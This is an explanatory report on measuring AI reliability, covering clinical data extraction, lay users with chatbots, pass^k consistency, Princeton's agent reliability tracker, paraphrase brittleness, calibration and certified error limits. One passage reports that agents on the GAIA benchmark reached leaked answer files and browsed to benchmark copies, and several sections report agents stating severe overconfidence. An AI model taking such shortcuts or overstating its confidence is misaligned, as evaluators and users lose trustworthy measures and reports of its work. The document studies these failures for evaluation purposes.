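The first two differ because some questions apply to every patient and others to only a few. Suppose a model answers a common question correctly for 24 of 25 patients and a rare one for 2 of 5. It gets 26 of 30 answers right, or 87%, but the average of its accuracy on the two questions (96% and 40%) is 68%. In the registry study, the easy questions came up more often, so counting every answer equally raised the result by 5.6 points.

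The third average is the highest because it leaves out the 75 questions with fewer than 20 answers. The published averages imply that accuracy on those 75 was about 68%. Matheson and colleagues had a good reason to exclude them, since a percentage based on a few patients is very uncertain. But their abstract gives the 91.5% and not the 84.0%, so someone who reads only the abstract will not learn that the models did much worse on the rarer questions.

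McKinney and colleagues call the first two "micro-averaging" and "macro-averaging", and advise researchers to report which they used. Both are valid. A hospital estimating how many errors to expect in its registry data should count every answer equally, provided its patients resemble those in the study. To decide which questions to hand over to a model, it needs the accuracy on each question.

Accuracy on individual questions ranged from 12% to 100% among the 157 questions with at least 20 answers. The models were always right about date of birth, sex, diabetes and high blood pressure. They were right only 68% of the time about whether the patient had ever had a heart attack, 20% about when the patient arrived, and 12% about the reason for the visit to the cardiac catheterisation lab. With at most 25 patients, 12% is about three correct answers, so the exact figures would probably change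 in a larger study, but the gap between 12% and 100% is far too wide to be due to chance.

Before seeing any AI answers, the specialists sorted the questions into six categories by how much clinical reasoning they required. Average accuracy fell from 96.1% on questions about whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event to 62.0% on questions about when events happened. However, the timing category has only four questions, and its average is lowered by arrival time (20%) and discharge time (60%). The other two must average about 84%. The clinical interpretation category is stronger evidence that accuracy falls as questions require more reasoning, because it has 22 questions and its accuracy was also significantly lower than on the simple ones.

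The timing questions were hard because a record often contains several conflicting times, for example in a triage note, an ambulance handover and a bill. Matheson and colleagues argue that the questions still had right answers, because the specialists agreed so often. They concede that the 98% agreement rate is an average dominated by easy questions, and they didn't measure it separately for the hard ones.

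The specialists chose which documents the models would see for each group of questions, which is help the models might not get in ordinary use. Two of the four researchers work for Carta Healthcare, the company that conducted the study, and the other two advise it.

Newer models still leave information out of their answers about patient records. In a test of reasoning over long patient records, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6.2 Sol the highest accuracy, 98.9%, but the highest completeness score, from Claude Sonnet 5.5, is only 64.8%. Such answers would rarely contradict the record, but a doctor reading them might well miss something important that the model omitted.

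### When members of the public ask

In all of these tests, someone gave the model a well-prepared question and marked its reply. Patients have to decide what to tell the model and what to do with its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference this makes in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK.

Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden, severe headache. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

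| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at naming a condition or choosing an action. The models alone scored at least 60 points higher than the people using them at naming a condition, and at least 12 points higher at choosing an action. The second gap is smaller mainly because the models were much worse at choosing an action than at naming a condition.

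In the conversations, participants often left out details the models needed and sometimes didn't use a model's correct suggestion. The models also reacted to small differences in wording. Two participants described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam results nor tests in which another language model played the patient predicted how well people would do when using a model. Simulated patients are cheap and now common in medical testing.

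The study tested models from spring 2024, so its percentages are not a reliable guide to current chatbots. Its participants were also acting out scenarios, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take the advice more seriously. Better medical knowledge alone would not have closed most of the gap, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario. A newer model could narrow the gap by asking better questions, but *LiveMedBench* found that models as recent as GPT-5.2 often still didn't ask.

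## Does a system give the right answer every time?

In the UK study, two people described a bleed around the brain in slightly different words and got opposite advice. A system can also give different answers to exactly the same message, so a tester who asks each question once can't tell whether a right answer was typical or lucky.

### Counting repeated successes

Suppose a tester runs a system *n* times on one task and it succeeds *c* times. Now pick *k* of those runs at random. The chance that at least one of them is a success is called pass@k, and the chance that all of them are is called pass^k. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs from *n*, then C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of the picks contain only failures and C(*c*, *k*) contain only successes. Therefore

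pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If a system succeeds in five out of six runs, there are 15 ways to pick four of the six. Every pick contains a success because only one run failed, so pass@4 is 1. Only five of the 15 picks leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or one third. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 48%, but averaged over many tests, that method overestimates the true chance of four successes, while the counting formula doesn't.

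When *k* is 1, both measures equal ordinary accuracy. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. A programmer who can run software tests on each attempt and keep one that works cares about pass@k, while pass^k matters to a company whose chatbot issues refunds unsupervised.

Here are two invented systems with the same accuracy:

| | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
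| System E fails a random 10% of runs | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| System F always fails the same 10% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

System E's chance of four successes in a row is 0.9⁴, or 66%, and its chance of 20 in a row is 12%. System F's figures stay the same however many times it repeats the tasks. System E is the better choice if somebody can check the answers and retry, and otherwise System F is better.

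### The Princeton study of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues applied this kind of test to AI agents. The final version of the study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning.

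Each agent attempted each task five times. For models with an adjustable temperature (the control for randomness in a model's output), the researchers set it to zero. At that setting, differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors and server load, which a user can't eliminate.

The researchers also changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. Software injected faults such as time-outs into the agents' tools, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. From all these runs, the researchers calculated twelve measures in four dimensions:

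| Dimension | What the measures compare |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and cost and time, across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faults, changed formats or reworded instructions, against ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence against its results (three measures) |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the violations were |

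If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. Robustness is accuracy under the changed condition divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests has a robustness to wording of 0.9. The score for cost or time is exp(−*v*), where *v* is the average ratio of the standard deviation across runs to the mean. If the standard deviation is typically half the mean, the score is 0.61.

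In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Accuracy in the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, and the overall reliability score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

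Part of this contrast comes from the scales. The least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness, which leaves the overall score little room to rise. The evidence for a lag is stronger for outcome consistency, which has more room to rise. An agent with 28% accuracy and one with 67% accuracy both score 0.69 on that measure.

The separate measures are more informative. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit and riskier to interrupt. For example, an agent that sometimes charges a card before checking the stock may charge a customer for an item that is out of stock if it stops halfway. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

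Most agents handled tool faults well but rewording less well, with robustness to rewording ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but the fault test was fairly mild. Its software triggered a fault in 20% of calls, then retried up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. That would leave the agent with a failure to handle in only about 2% of calls, whereas rewording affects every task from the start.

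The study also uses only two benchmarks and runs each with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). Another scaffold could give quite different results.

### A mistake in the consistency formula

The first version of the study had an error in its measure of outcome consistency. The researchers meant to score each task as one minus the ratio of its variance across runs to a maximum. For pass-or-fail results, that variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs that pass. But they used a formula for estimating the variance of a wider population from a small sample, which made the figure 25% too large for five runs, and they divided it by *p*(1 − *p*) instead of the maximum. The ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, and all of these tasks scored zero because the software turned negative scores into zero.

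Four readers noticed the problem independently. The corrected version uses the variance actually observed and compares it with 1/4, the largest value it can take:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/(1/4) = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | Old score | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The old measure was effectively the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. It is still useful, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that fails one run in five from one that succeeds about half the time.

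### Does the formula reward consistent failure?

One objection to the corrected formula is that an agent gets a perfect consistency score on a task it fails five times out of five. In the table, the tracker's least accurate agent, with 17% accuracy, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.69 of the agent with 67% accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want to separate how steadily an agent behaves from how capable it is. A user can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks. Their formula gives System E a consistency of 0.64 and System F a consistency of 1, which is the right order for someone who needs to know which tasks will fail.

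But the formula doesn't fully separate consistency from accuracy. For a given accuracy *a*, the lowest possible score is (2*a* − 1)², which an agent gets when it has the same chance of success on every task. This minimum is 0.44 for an agent with 17% accuracy and only 0.11 for one with 67%. The less accurate agent's score of 0.80 is 64% of the way from its minimum to 1, and the more accurate agent's 0.69 is 65% of the way. After this adjustment, the two are about equally consistent, so a buyer should compare outcome consistency only between agents of similar accuracy, or make the adjustment first.

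High consistency is also not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. They suggest that users ignore any measure that conflicts with their purpose.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

A more basic objection is that developers only need to make models more capable, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from always right, and will probably fall short for some time because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

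The strength of this reply depends on the system's accuracy and on how many times in a row it has to succeed. If its accuracy is *a*, its pass^k is between *aᵏ*, when failures are random, and *a*, when it always fails the same tasks. At 60% accuracy, pass^4 can be anywhere from 13% to 60%, so accuracy is a poor guide to it. At 99%, the range is only 96% to 99%, and the objection is much stronger. But if the system has to succeed 100 times in a row, the range at 99% accuracy is 37% to 99%.

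The tracker also partly supports the objection. The four most accurate agents, with accuracies from 75% to 80%, have the highest outcome consistency, at 0.81 to 0.87. But accuracy on a benchmark, however high, doesn't guarantee robustness. An agent can be right 99% of the time on the benchmark's own wording and do much worse when users word the tasks differently.

### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

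Repeating a test doesn't help if the test is faulty. When researchers at Princeton University checked their setup for the GAIA benchmark, they found three ways an agent could get to the answers. The file describing each task also contained its answer, and it was in a folder the agent could open. Other folders had names that revealed the task came from GAIA. And agents allowed to browse the web went straight to sites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers removed the answers and the revealing folder names, and blocked the common sites.

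Other faults made the agents look worse. One missing software component caused every task with an Excel file to fail. Such a fault lowers accuracy but can raise outcome consistency, because the agent fails in every run. An agent that finds the leaked answer each time will also look very consistent.

When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents, and predictability and safety rose for almost all, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. An agent that handles a task properly and is confident that it has looks overconfident if the reference answer is wrong. But it can be marked wrong on that task every time, so removing the task needn't change its consistency.

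*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that testers should read the record of what an agent did in each run. In its customer-service example, a tester who relied only on the initial pass^5 results would have badly misjudged the agents' capability, reliability and safety. The paper argues that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, and so rejects the objection that only outcomes matter and that success by an unexpected shortcut still counts. For example, an agent that copied the answers to the GAIA benchmark could not use that shortcut in a real office, where there would be no answer file.

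### Easy questions, sixteen times

The Princeton tasks are long and complicated, so failures there may not be surprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants. The variants require the same skill but change surface details, such as names or layout, and may also change the answer.

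The researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools. For each family, they calculated pass^4 on each of the four prompts and multiplied the results, which gives the chance that all sixteen attempts, four on each prompt, succeed. This measure is so strict that a model that gets 23 of its 24 runs on a family right scores only one third, because the prompt with the failure has a pass^4 of one third. If a model fails any prompt three times out of six, the family scores zero.

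| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt | All sixteen tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

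Each of the top five models was right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when all sixteen attempts had to succeed. The margins of error on the last column are 4 to 8 points, so models next to each other in the table may not really differ.

The last column reflects very little randomness for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's score barely falls between one try and four tries at the same prompt, so when it fails a prompt, it nearly always fails every time. If it failed 2.2% of its attempts at random, it would get all sixteen right only 70% of the time. If it always failed the same 2.2% of prompts, scattered over the families, the figure would be about 91%, close to the actual 92.4%. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model fails in all six runs and half from prompts that it fails only sometimes.

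Failures that repeat are useful to a user who can recognise the prompts that cause them, as with System F, but here those prompts are difficult to recognise. Among the top twelve models, in most families where a model failed, it failed only one prompt and got the other three right in all six runs. A model that fails one prompt is only slightly more likely than usual to fail its near-copies. Many models often failed the same difficult prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, while the other three prompts together accounted for 11.

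About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. More reasoning didn't help much with this. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for all sixteen attempts rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

### Chosen to be failed

These failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers chose the prompts for their difficulty. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they kept a variant only if at least one of seven models did. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so the prompts were not chosen for those models' mistakes. But new models often share the weaknesses of older ones from the same company.

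The selection may also have affected the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had three of the seven models, and OpenAI had one. A prompt that is hard only for OpenAI's models was therefore less likely to get into the benchmark, which may have helped OpenAI's models rank highest. Refusals also count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 4 points.

The comparison with people is weaker than the benchmark's name suggests. Four people each tried the 315 candidate original prompts once, without a calculator or other tools, and got 80.3% right. The researchers then dropped ambiguous prompts and those that fewer than three of the four people had solved. People got 90.8% right on the remaining 136, which is lower than the best models' accuracy on a single try.

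Nobody asked people to answer the variants or to repeat a prompt, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. If people made random slips at the same rate on every attempt, they would get all sixteen right only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because some are more careful than others and some prompts are harder. These results don't show that models are less dependable than people on simple tasks, but they do suggest that different tasks are hard for people and models, since people did best on the vision prompts, where the models did worst.

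### The same question in other words

A benchmark normally asks each question in one wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, now old, on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, using the original wording and five paraphrases of each question written by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU.

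One explanation is that the models had seen the original wording in training. If so, older benchmarks should show the drop in more models. The researchers found a slight tendency in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. They also had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand, so some may have changed the meaning.

The models' ranking hardly changed, so the original wording is usually enough to tell which of two very different models is better. A consistent model can still be inaccurate, and among the smaller models in the study, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent. Six models scored almost identically on every benchmark, at about 24% overall. A model that always picked the same option number would get about that score, and it would never change its answer when the question was reworded.

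Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, studied how success is spread across questions. They define a question's accessibility, *A*, as the chance that a model correctly answers one of its possible wordings, chosen at random. One model wrote the alternative wordings, and two other models checked that the meaning was the same. Human annotators agreed with these checks 97% to 98% of the time.

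A question is brittle for a model if the model gets it right in some wordings and wrong in others. The median model's share of brittle questions was 55% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 37% on MMLU, and 20% to 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and one tool-use benchmark. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, a hard test of facts, because the models got most of its questions wrong in every wording.

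If a model's chance of answering one wording of a question correctly is *A*, its accessibility, then its chance of answering all of *k* different wordings correctly is *Aᵏ*, and its chance of answering at least one correctly is 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ. Averaged over all questions, these are the equivalents of pass^k and pass@k for different wordings. On the tool-use benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average accessibility. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when the model had to answer all five wordings correctly, and 6.8 points behind when one correct answer was enough.

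Faghih and colleagues found such reversals in 53% of the 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points. Much of this follows from arithmetic. With two wordings of a question, the chance of answering both correctly is *A*² and the chance of answering at least one correctly is 2*A* − *A*², which add up to 2*A*. If two models have exactly the same average, any lead in one measure must therefore be matched by an equal deficit in the other. The size of the reversals matters more to a buyer than how often they occur. In 11 of the 118 pairs, both gaps were larger than 2 points.

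The researchers also tested whether rewording a question changes the correctness of the answer more often than repeating it does. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings, five times each. Rewording had the larger effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's results differed between two repeats 6.6% of the time and between two wordings 17.2% of the time. Spreading five attempts over five wordings lowered the chance that all of them succeeded by up to 11.3 percentage points. A pass^k figure from a single wording is therefore likely to be too high for a product whose users word their questions differently.

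An update can make a model more accurate but less dependable. When Faghih and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on MMLU rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it got right in every wording fell by 4.4 points. Most of the models in this study are small or no longer current, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's best systems.

Testing a system on several wordings of a question need not take more runs than an ordinary test. Faghih and colleagues compared asking every question once with asking half of the questions in two wordings each, which takes the same number of runs. They found that both methods estimated average performance with about the same precision on every benchmark except the smallest, which had 106 questions.

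## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Repeating an easy question to GPT-6.2 Astra rarely exposed its mistakes, because the model tended to fail the same prompts in every run. Users could still catch such mistakes if the system warned them, for example by reporting low confidence in answers it is likely to get wrong. Testers usually ask the system to give its confidence in each answer as a percentage, then compare those percentages with how often the answers are correct.

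### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives many answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. To measure this, a tester sorts the answers into bands by confidence, such as 70% to 79%, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the calibration error.

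Discrimination is how well a system's confidence ratings rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and ratings unrelated to correctness score 0.5.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence *c*, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

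Brier score = Σ(*c* − *y*)² / *n*

A lower Brier score is better, and a system that always states 50% gets 0.25. A system scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The score depends on calibration, discrimination and accuracy.

Here are two invented systems that each answer ten questions and get seven right:

| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
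| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System G | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| System H | 99% | 90% | 26 points | 1 | 0.24 |

System G is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user find the three wrong answers. Although System H is badly overconfident, a user who knows how its ratings relate to its accuracy can accept only answers rated above 95% and get seven right answers and no wrong ones. System G still has the better Brier score.

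Poor calibration is often easy to repair, because a tester can use past results to fit a formula that lowers the percentages. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), such an adjustment removed a 44-point overconfidence from 554 decisions by the older model GPT-4.1. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, was 0.64 before the adjustment and 0.62 after. Rescaling the percentages changes their order little or not at all, so someone who wants to catch errors should look at discrimination first.

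### How well current systems do

In the Princeton study of AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, all the agents were severely overconfident. For all but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did modestly better, discarding the low-confidence results raised accuracy no more than discarding results at random.

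The most accurate of the 15 agents in Princeton University's tracker has 80% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.54. The highest AUROC in the group is 0.75. The overall reliability score doesn't show this weakness clearly because its predictability component is one minus the Brier score. The most accurate agent would have scored 0.84 for predictability if it had given 80% confidence on every task, but its actual ratings scored 0.81. Only three of the 15 agents scored higher than they would have by giving their own average accuracy as their confidence every time. An agent may not have its average in advance, but a buyer with test results does, so most of these ratings gave the buyer little new information.

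All eight models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a test with images. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 60 points for the most overconfident model. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), web-searching agents had an average confidence of 77% halfway through their tasks and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded.

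In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on finance questions about invented documents and reports that a model's stated confidence is the same whether its answer is right or wrong. In a separate test on reading charts and tables, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average confidence of 98% but an accuracy of 84%, while Claude Fable 5 had an average confidence of 89% and an accuracy of 97%.

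Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent can be well calibrated on each step of a long task but badly calibrated on the whole task, partly because errors on different steps are linked. They also found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps taken alone.

Some results are more encouraging. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models rated their own work on physical tasks, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.93, all above chance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that confidence ratings are useful for ranking but not as probabilities. It suggests that agents are overconfident because they rate an action after committing to it.

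Unsolved mathematics problems provide a real case resembling System H. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% each time.

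However, its AUROC was 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could reasonably use the ratings to decide which problem to try first. But the size of the difference between the two success rates is very uncertain, because the model solved only nine problems and some of them share a method of proof.

### Accepting some answers and passing on the rest

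Selective answering puts confidence ratings to practical use. The operator sets a threshold, accepts answers rated above it and passes the other questions to a person. Coverage is the share of questions on which the operator accepts the system's answer. Here is an invented system that would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all:

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
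| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 32 | 4% |
| 95% | 50% | 5 | 1% |

A seller who advertises only the 1% error rate leaves out that a person has to handle half the work. The error rate needs to appear alongside the share of work left to people, because almost any system with some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

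The best threshold depends on how bad an unnoticed error is compared with passing a question to a person. If the error is ten times as bad, the operator should accept an answer when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. The *AA-Omniscience* index instead applies the same penalty for a wrong guess to every user. This calculation of the threshold works only if the ratings are well calibrated, so calibration still matters to an operator who has no test results to set the threshold with.

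A threshold that ignores calibration can waste a lot of effort. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a 90% confidence threshold on exam questions flagged 37 of GPT-6 Luna's answers in Spanish and 45 in English. Only three of the flagged Spanish answers and four of the English ones were wrong, because the model was more accurate than its confidence ratings implied. Microsoft-Decision-1 was instead overconfident on a set of diagnostic cases. Its ratings separated right from wrong answers fairly well (AUROC 0.81), but its calibration error was 33 points, so it would need a much higher threshold.

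### How to certify an error limit

An operator can go beyond choosing a sensible threshold and obtain a statistical guarantee about the error rate among accepted answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the error limit, say 5%, and the acceptable risk of certifying a system that exceeds it, also usually 5%.
2. Collect questions with known answers that are typical of future use. Nobody should have used them to develop the system or its confidence ratings.
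3. Run the system on these held-out questions. At a threshold chosen beforehand, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
4. Find the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring.
5. If this upper bound is no higher than the limit, certify the threshold and keep it fixed.

When there are no errors, this is the calculation behind the rule of three. Fifty-nine accepted answers with no errors are enough to certify a 5% limit, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. With one error, the operator needs 93 accepted answers.

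An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one has to allow for the possibility that it did well by chance. In *Unanimously Wrong*, a study of medical questions, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested 20 thresholds in each of two groups, making 40 tests, so they divided the 5% risk by 40. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a standard method that picks from 100 thresholds without this correction. The method exceeded the error limit in 9% to 11% of trials instead of the intended 5%, even though the test questions came from the same pool as the held-out ones. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of held-out questions, but choosing among thresholds without the correction probably contributed.

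The guarantee holds even if the confidence ratings are poor, although the operator can then accept fewer answers. But the held-out and future questions must be independent draws from the same population. A new group of users, a different mix of cases or an update to the model breaks this assumption. The reference answers must also be correct. Even when every assumption holds, the procedure can, up to 5% of the time, certify a system that exceeds the limit.

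### A limit that fails within a topic

The guarantee covers the average over all accepted answers, which can hide a very poor topic. Suppose a system gets 2% of answers wrong on topics that make up 80% of the accepted questions, and 42% wrong on the other 20%:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 1.6% + 8.4% = 10%

A certificate for a 10% limit on the overall error rate would be accurate, but someone who asks only about the difficult topics would get wrong answers 42% of the time. If those topics grew to half of all accepted questions, the overall error rate would rise to 22%, above the certified limit.

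Salem and colleagues measured this effect with three small models on school science questions. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the standard method exceeded a 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. They then gave each difficulty level its own threshold and divided the permitted risk among the groups. The two more accurate models then had no violations in 500 trials, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for one and from 70% to 48% for the other. On a harder benchmark, one of these two models answered no questions and the other still exceeded the limit in its worst group.

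### Eight votes for the same wrong answer

Agreement between several answers to the same question is often used in place of a system's stated confidence. Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a medical system that samples eight answers to each question. If the answers differ, the system searches for evidence and tries again, up to eight rounds in total. The researchers compare this process to a panel of physicians, but all eight answers come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, so they are likely to share its misconceptions.

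All eight first-round answers agreed on 746 MedQA exam questions, but they were wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). On a much harder benchmark, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The number of votes can't separate right from wrong among unanimous answers, because they all have eight votes.

The researchers therefore had the system search for evidence against each unanimous answer and reconsider. In one case, a patient had a stroke and developed pneumonia after a week in hospital. All eight answers named a bacterium typical of infections caught outside hospital. After the search, all eight changed to the correct one. But the majority answer changed in only 14% of the cases where the unanimous answer was wrong, and it also changed in 4% of the cases where it was right.

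A score that combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another had an AUROC of 0.69. Wang and colleagues used it to certify a 15% error limit. The system accepted 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. The 15% limit is lenient, since the error rate on all unanimous answers was already below it. They could certify a 10% limit only after adding more held-out questions, and the share accepted then fell to 22%.

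The 15% limit held overall but not in every specialty:

| Specialty | Unanimous questions | Wrong among unanimous | Coverage | Wrong among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency medicine | 42 | 26.2% | 57% | 19.1% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 51 | 11.8% | 66% | 14.5% |
| Haematology | 29 | 17.2% | 69% | 13.3% |
| Gastroenterology | 57 | 15.8% | 60% | 11.1% |
| Infectious diseases | 36 | 13.9% | 57% | 10.0% |
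| Cardiology | 42 | 14.3% | 70% | 9.0% |
| Paediatrics | 35 | 11.4% | 60% | 8.9% |
| Nephrology | 30 | 13.3% | 59% | 8.4% |
| Neurology | 37 | 10.8% | 49% | 7.7% |
| Psychiatry | 33 | 12.1% | 59% | 7.3% |
| Endocrinology | 51 | 11.8% | 52% | 4.0% |

In obstetrics and gynaecology, the accepted answers were wrong more often than the unanimous answers as a whole, so the score did worse there than choosing at random. Wang and colleagues suggest that emergency cases lead to the same hasty assumption in all eight answers. But the 26.2% error rate comes from only 11 wrong answers out of 42. If all 11 specialties had the same true error rate, at least one would show a rate this high roughly one time in five. The table is good evidence that nobody has shown that the limit holds in emergency medicine, but weaker evidence that the true error rate is higher there.

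### Three tiers for clinical cases

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested a procedure that may end up accepting no answers automatically. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, diagnosed 1,605 cases, mostly by questioning a simulated patient and ordering tests. The same model then rated whether the collected evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis, without seeing its own diagnosis or reasoning. The hospital would accept the model's diagnoses for roughly the top-rated half of cases and pass the rest to clinicians.

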